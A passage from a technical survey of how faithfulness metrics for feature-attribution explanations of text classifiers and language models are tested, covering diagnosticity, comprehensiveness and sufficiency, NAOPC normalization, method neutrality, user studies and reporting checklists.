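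1. Pick a text and explain the model's prediction with one of six procedures: LIME, occlusion, or one of two versions each of plain and integrated gradients. (The two versions combine a word's many scores by averaging them or by taking the length of the vector.)
2. Give every word in the same text a random score between 0 and 1.
3. Check whether the metric scores the real explanation as better than the random one.
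4. Repeat for 8,000 pairs and report the share of successes.

The table shows the average percentages over two film-review datasets and one of news articles.

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Decision flip, most informative token | 8.07 | 10.47 |
| Decision flip, fraction of tokens | 67.62 | 64.04 |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.69 | 75.53 |
| Sufficiency | 73.60 | 75.14 |
| Importance correlation | 66.91 | 70.97 |
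| Monotonicity | 73.34 | 74.87 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest averages on both models and need only five model runs per text. The single-token decision flip scores low mainly because it produces many ties, which count as failures. Removing one word rarely changes the label, so both explanations usually score 0.

The evidence for the recommendation is weaker than it appears from the table. On both models, monotonicity is within 0.3 percentage points of sufficiency. Chan and colleagues prove that if each real explanation has a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$ of being more faithful than its random partner, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true diagnosticity. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the estimate could be off by five points, more than the gap between the top three metrics. The error may well be that large, because one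 version of the gradient averages a word's entries, and Bastings and colleagues found that averaging can make gradients much less precise. Comprehensiveness scores the random explanation higher in about a quarter of pairs, and either the metric or the real explanation may be at fault.

A more basic limit is that the unfaithful explanation is always a set of random scores, so the test doesn't show whether a metric can distinguish a good method from a slightly better one. Suppose a metric checks only whether one decisive word is in the top tenth of the ranking. Every competent method passes, and random scores pass about one time in ten, so the metric's diagnosticity is about 90%. Yet it gives all competent methods the same score, so it can't rank them. Tests with a finer known order, such as the increasing amounts of noise in *F-Fidelity*, avoid this problem. Causal diagnosticity avoids random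 explanations by editing the model's facts.

Zhao and Aletras used diagnosticity to support their soft scores, which damage each word in proportion to its attribution. Across five attribution methods and four datasets, they report an average diagnosticity of 0.529 for soft comprehensiveness and 0.394 for the ordinary version, and 0.462 for soft sufficiency and 0.349 for the ordinary version. The soft versions did better in 16 of 18 comparisons.

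These numbers are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. For BERT on film-review sentences and news articles, Chan and colleagues report a diagnosticity of about 75% for comprehensiveness, while Zhao and Aletras report about 41%. Zhao and Aletras do not discuss the gap. One possible reason is that their normalised scores count any rise in probability as zero, so two explanations can tie at zero. They also used attention, DeepLIFT and three other gradient-based or attention-based methods, but not LIME or occlusion. Without ties, random guessing would score 0.5, so 0.529 is a modest result. Soft comprehensiveness scored below 0.45 on two of the four datasets.

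The choice between soft and ordinary comprehensiveness also changes which attribution method looks best. DeepLIFT beat random scores more often than any other method under soft comprehensiveness (0.561), but it was second from last under the ordinary version (0.372). The rank correlation between the two versions across all five methods is again −0.8. For sufficiency, however, the soft and ordinary versions rank the methods in nearly the same order.

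Choosing the number of words to remove or keep by picking the highest score can also make the test less informative. On a reading-comprehension dataset, Zhao and Aletras found that the ordinary scores were higher when the explanation contained 30% of the words than when it contained 20%, but diagnosticity was lower. Random selections of 30% of the words often contain enough of the important ones to score comparably to real explanations.

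### A common scale

The possible values of a removal score depend on the model as well as the explanation. Edin and colleagues show this with four small models, including the linear model from the earlier worked example. Each model has four inputs, all equal to 1, and an output of 1.

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
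| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The highest value is the best possible comprehensiveness, and the lowest is the best possible sufficiency. The second model relies mostly on one input, so removing that input in the first step lowers the output by 0.7. Exactly correct attributions therefore score 0.90 for comprehensiveness on the second model but only 0.75 on the first.

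The "or" and "and" models differ because their inputs interact. In the "or" model, removing $x_1$ changes nothing while $x_2$ remains. The best order for comprehensiveness is $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$, which gives drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, an average of 0.60. In the "and" model, removing $x_1$ alone lowers the output by 0.7, and removing $x_3$ next brings it to zero. The drops are 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.925. Even the worst order for the "and" model, $x_3, x_4, x_1, x_2$, averages 0.65, which is a higher comprehensiveness than the best order for the "or" model achieves.

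The "or" model also shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict in a very simple network, because no single ranking of the inputs gets the best score on both. To get the best comprehensiveness score, a ranking must put $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the top two, but to get the best sufficiency score, it must put one of them in the bottom two. The sufficiency test then removes that input early, which has no effect while the other remains.

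#### Normalization

Edin and colleagues rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

(The formula printed in their paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, apparently by mistake, since their algorithm subtracts the lower one.) The correct attributions for both linear models now get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

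The limits are hard to find. An exhaustive search tries every order of removal, and a 12-word text has about 479 million. A faster search could run the model once on each subset of the words, since AOPC depends only on those outputs. Twelve words have 4,096 subsets, but that number doubles with every extra word. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up the orders one word at a time and keeps only the $B$ most promising at each step. This takes on the order of $B \cdot N^2$ model runs for $N$ words, compared with $N$ for the raw score. With $B = 5$ and 100 words, that is 50,000 runs instead of 100, which takes about a minute per text for BERT on a data-centre graphics processor. A 512-token text took about ten minutes.

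Edin and colleagues found that five orders were enough on most of their datasets, but the news articles needed 1,000. They suspect that several words had to be removed together before the prediction changed, so a narrow search missed the best combinations. A search that misses the true limits makes the range look too small and distorts the normalised scores.

They measured the effect of normalization on 12 language models and eight attribution methods. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between the raw and normalized rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order did not change.

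| Dataset | Methods: comprehensiveness | Methods: sufficiency | Models: comprehensiveness | Models: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Long film reviews | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| News articles | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The order of methods on a given model mostly survives, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.99. The order of models is much less secure, with correlations from 0.25 to 1.00. A correlation of 0.25 means that normalization reversed about 38% of the pairs. (The sentence-pair and news datasets probably had no more than four models each, so their extreme values are uncertain.)

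Normalization cannot reorder the methods on a single input, because it shifts and scales all their scores by the same amounts. It can still change the methods' averages across inputs, because inputs with a narrow range count for more after normalization. In this constructed example, the two inputs have the ranges of the two linear models.

| Method | First input (0.50 to 0.75) | Second input (0.35 to 0.90) | Raw average | Normalised average |
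|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.47 |

Edin and colleagues think normalization is unnecessary when comparing methods on one model. Their correlations support this as a rule of thumb, but normalization could still change which of two methods with close scores ranks higher.

Normalization does not solve the problem of out-of-distribution inputs. The search looks for the removal orders that change the model's output most and least, and the effects of some of these orders may come from how the model reacts to unusual fragments. A normalized score of 1 means that no known order does better on the removal test, but the explanation may still be incorrect.

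#### Comparisons across models

Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared raw scores across models. One is by Hase and colleagues, whose mask-trained models may have had different score limits from the ordinary ones.

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and used LIME and KernelSHAP to explain the models' answers on eight datasets. They conclude that pruning makes explanations less faithful, which held in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. Their main results are still raw comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, although two of the four authors also worked on normalised AOPC.

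Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that pruning can lower a model's confidence, which tends to lower both scores. Suppose the original model gives an answer a probability of 0.95, the pruned model gives it 0.75, and removing words never lowers either probability below 0.50. Comprehensiveness can then be at most 0.45 for the original model and 0.25 for the pruned one, however good the explanation is.

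In one experiment on film-review sentences, removing 16 layers from Qwen-3 8B lowered comprehensiveness from 0.354 to 0.280, which counts as worse, and sufficiency from 0.367 to 0.216, which counts as better. A narrower range of probabilities would lower both scores even if the explanations were equally good. The explanations may have become less faithful, but one cannot tell from the raw scores.

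### Neutrality between methods

Some attribution methods compute their scores by removing elements, and the most common metrics test them the same way. Ju and colleagues therefore object that such metrics measure similarity between methods.

The importance correlation compares an element's score with $S(x \setminus x_i)$, and occlusion's score is $S(x)$ minus that same number. Occlusion therefore gets a perfect score of 1 whenever it removes elements in the same way as the test and the elements do not all have the same effect. This is true for any model, even one whose inputs interact so strongly that removing single elements reveals little about it.

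This overlap probably also inflated the diagnosticity of the importance correlation. Occlusion supplied about a sixth of the real explanations in Chan and colleagues' experiment. If occlusion and the test both deleted words, the metric would have ranked nearly all of these explanations above random ones automatically. Its diagnosticity of 66.91% on BERT would then fall to about 60% for the other methods alone.

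The advantage is smaller for other metrics. When a test removes a single element, no method can beat occlusion on comprehensiveness, because occlusion picks the element whose removal lowers the probability most. When the test removes several elements together, interactions between them also affect the probability, so another method may score higher. In the "cop story" example, occlusion came last on the decision flip.

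LIME, like removal tests, uses texts with missing words, and in ERASER it had the best removal scores on film reviews. That may be because it was the most faithful method, or because the test resembled its procedure. Tests that don't remove words help to separate these possibilities. In one, Bastings and colleagues planted words in film-review sentences as shortcuts for BERT to learn. The length of the gradient identified these words at least as well as LIME did, and clearly better when the shortcut involved two words. The models and datasets differ, so this does not prove that removal scores overrate LIME, but it is a reason not to rely on those scores alone.

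Whether a metric is unfair to a method also depends on what the scores should mean. In the earlier one-variable network, the output is flat around $x = 2$, so the gradient there is 0, while occlusion gives $x$ a score of 1. Setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 1, as occlusion predicts, but lowering $x$ by 0.1 does not change it, as the gradient predicts. A removal test therefore ranks occlusion first and a test with small changes ranks the gradient first, and each ranking is correct for the kind of change tested. Removal is the more natural test for a word, which is either present or absent, but it may not be for a sensor reading.

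Researchers can also make a metric less neutral by tuning a new method on it while leaving competing methods at their default settings, or by altering the model to inflate the scores, as Hsia and colleagues' wrapper does.

### Usefulness to people

A method could score best on a sound metric and still make no difference to the people who read its explanations. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of explanation on 179 people, most of whom had no experience of process mining. The participants judged loan applications taken from a Dutch lender's log, to which some invented details, such as income and credit score, had been added. A random forest had used counts of events to predict whether the lender would accept each application.

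Each participant saw the same four predictions, two right and two wrong. They decided whether to accept each application, read an explanation, and decided again. Chae and colleagues told half the groups that the model was 96% accurate and the other half that it was 63% accurate, though every group saw the same model, which was 85% accurate. The first two changes in the table are pooled from the reported group averages. The last column gives satisfaction on a five-point scale.

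| Explanation | Change in correct decisions, out of 4 | p-value | Satisfaction: told 96% / told 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance (LIME) | +0.20 | 0.096 | 3.66 / 3.39 |
| If-then rule (Anchors) | +0.05 | 0.689 | 3.80 / 3.61 |
| Counterfactual (DiCE) | +0.31 | 0.002 | 3.41 / 3.19 |

Only counterfactual explanations significantly improved participants' decisions, yet participants liked them least. They liked the rules best, although the rules hardly changed their performance. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring decisions.

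The advantage of counterfactuals over feature importance is less certain. Chae and colleagues tested whether each kind improved decisions, but not whether one improved them more than the other, and the gap between the two is only about 0.1 decisions. With four cases, the result may also depend on how informative those particular counterfactuals were. Counterfactuals raised the average number of correct decisions by 0.45 in the group told that the model was 63% accurate, but by 0.15 in the group told that it was 96% accurate. On average, participants in every group initially agreed with the model more than three times out of four, although always agreeing with it would have led to two correct decisions out of four.

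Chae and colleagues did not measure the correctness of their explanations, so their study cannot show whether higher scores lead to better decisions. Researchers could test this directly by giving people explanations of the same kind from several methods with different scores, and checking whether their decisions improve with the scores. But better decisions would not prove that the explanations were correct, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation shows.

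*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a system that explains in words why a language model is uncertain about a factual claim, based on agreements and conflicts between passages of evidence. One version steers the model's attention towards the relevant passages, while the other only mentions them in the prompt. The steered version scored higher on faithfulness, but people rated the prompted version as more helpful. Ranking by faithfulness can therefore reverse the order that readers prefer, although the study measured their ratings and not their decisions.

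The same work tests whether attributions can show where a model's answer came from. For instance, if a model takes its answer from a passage that contradicts what it has learned, a useful explanation should highlight the answer in that passage. Integrated gradients and attention, two common choices, did this poorly. A user who needs to know which document an answer came from should choose a method by how well it does on such a test rather than by its average removal score.

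### What to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a checklist of ten things that studies using attribution scores should report. The right-hand column below gives a made-up example for a model that predicts late insurance claims.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output explained | An LSTM's probability that the claim will be late |
| Units and display | Single events, with signs kept when combining embedding scores |
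| Baseline | 100 reference claims from the training data |
| Meaning of absence | Replacement events drawn without regard to the events that remain |
| Path or sampling design | 2,000 sampled subsets per claim |
| Axioms satisfied | Scores add up to the difference from the average reference output |
| Approximation and randomness | Random seeds, and the spread of scores over ten runs |
| Sanity check | Similarity to explanations of a model with random weights |
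| Faithfulness and stability | Comprehensiveness at five cut-offs, and max-sensitivity |
| Known failure modes | Two activities that nearly always occur together |

The first five items on the checklist determine what the scores mean, so two papers that differ on them may not disagree. When two methods give different explanations, the checklist recommends first checking that both explain the same output in the same units. Researchers should then compare the baselines and the treatment of absent elements, and estimate each method's approximation error with more samples. They should report a real disagreement only if all of this matches.

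The checklist's minimum is one faithfulness metric and one stability metric, but elsewhere the same paper recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. The checklist also deals more with single attribution methods than with comparisons between them. A comparison requires a random baseline on the same inputs, normalised scores if the models differ, and the spread of the differences between methods across inputs, since a few texts may account for a gap in the averages.

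Different types of explanation are also hard to compare because they differ in size. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (first published in 2025) compares single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of longer spans, such as a phrase in a claim and the matching phrase in the evidence. The three top-ranked pairs of tokens can contain six tokens, and three pairs of four-token spans can contain 24. Removing 24 tokens will usually lower the prediction more than removing three single tokens, whichever explanation is better. The paper therefore adjusts the cut-off to the number of tokens in each type of explanation.

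With that adjustment, pairs of spans did best on most of the properties tested, including agreement with human annotations and how well the explanations helped to simulate the model. Single tokens did best on comprehensiveness. Even with equal numbers of tokens, the tests are not fully equal, because removing scattered words leaves gaps throughout the text, while removing a whole phrase leaves the rest intact. Sahatova and colleagues suspected a similar effect when they overwrote scattered events in loan applications. A fair random baseline should therefore match the explanation's shape as well as its size, so that spans are compared with random spans and single words with random single words.
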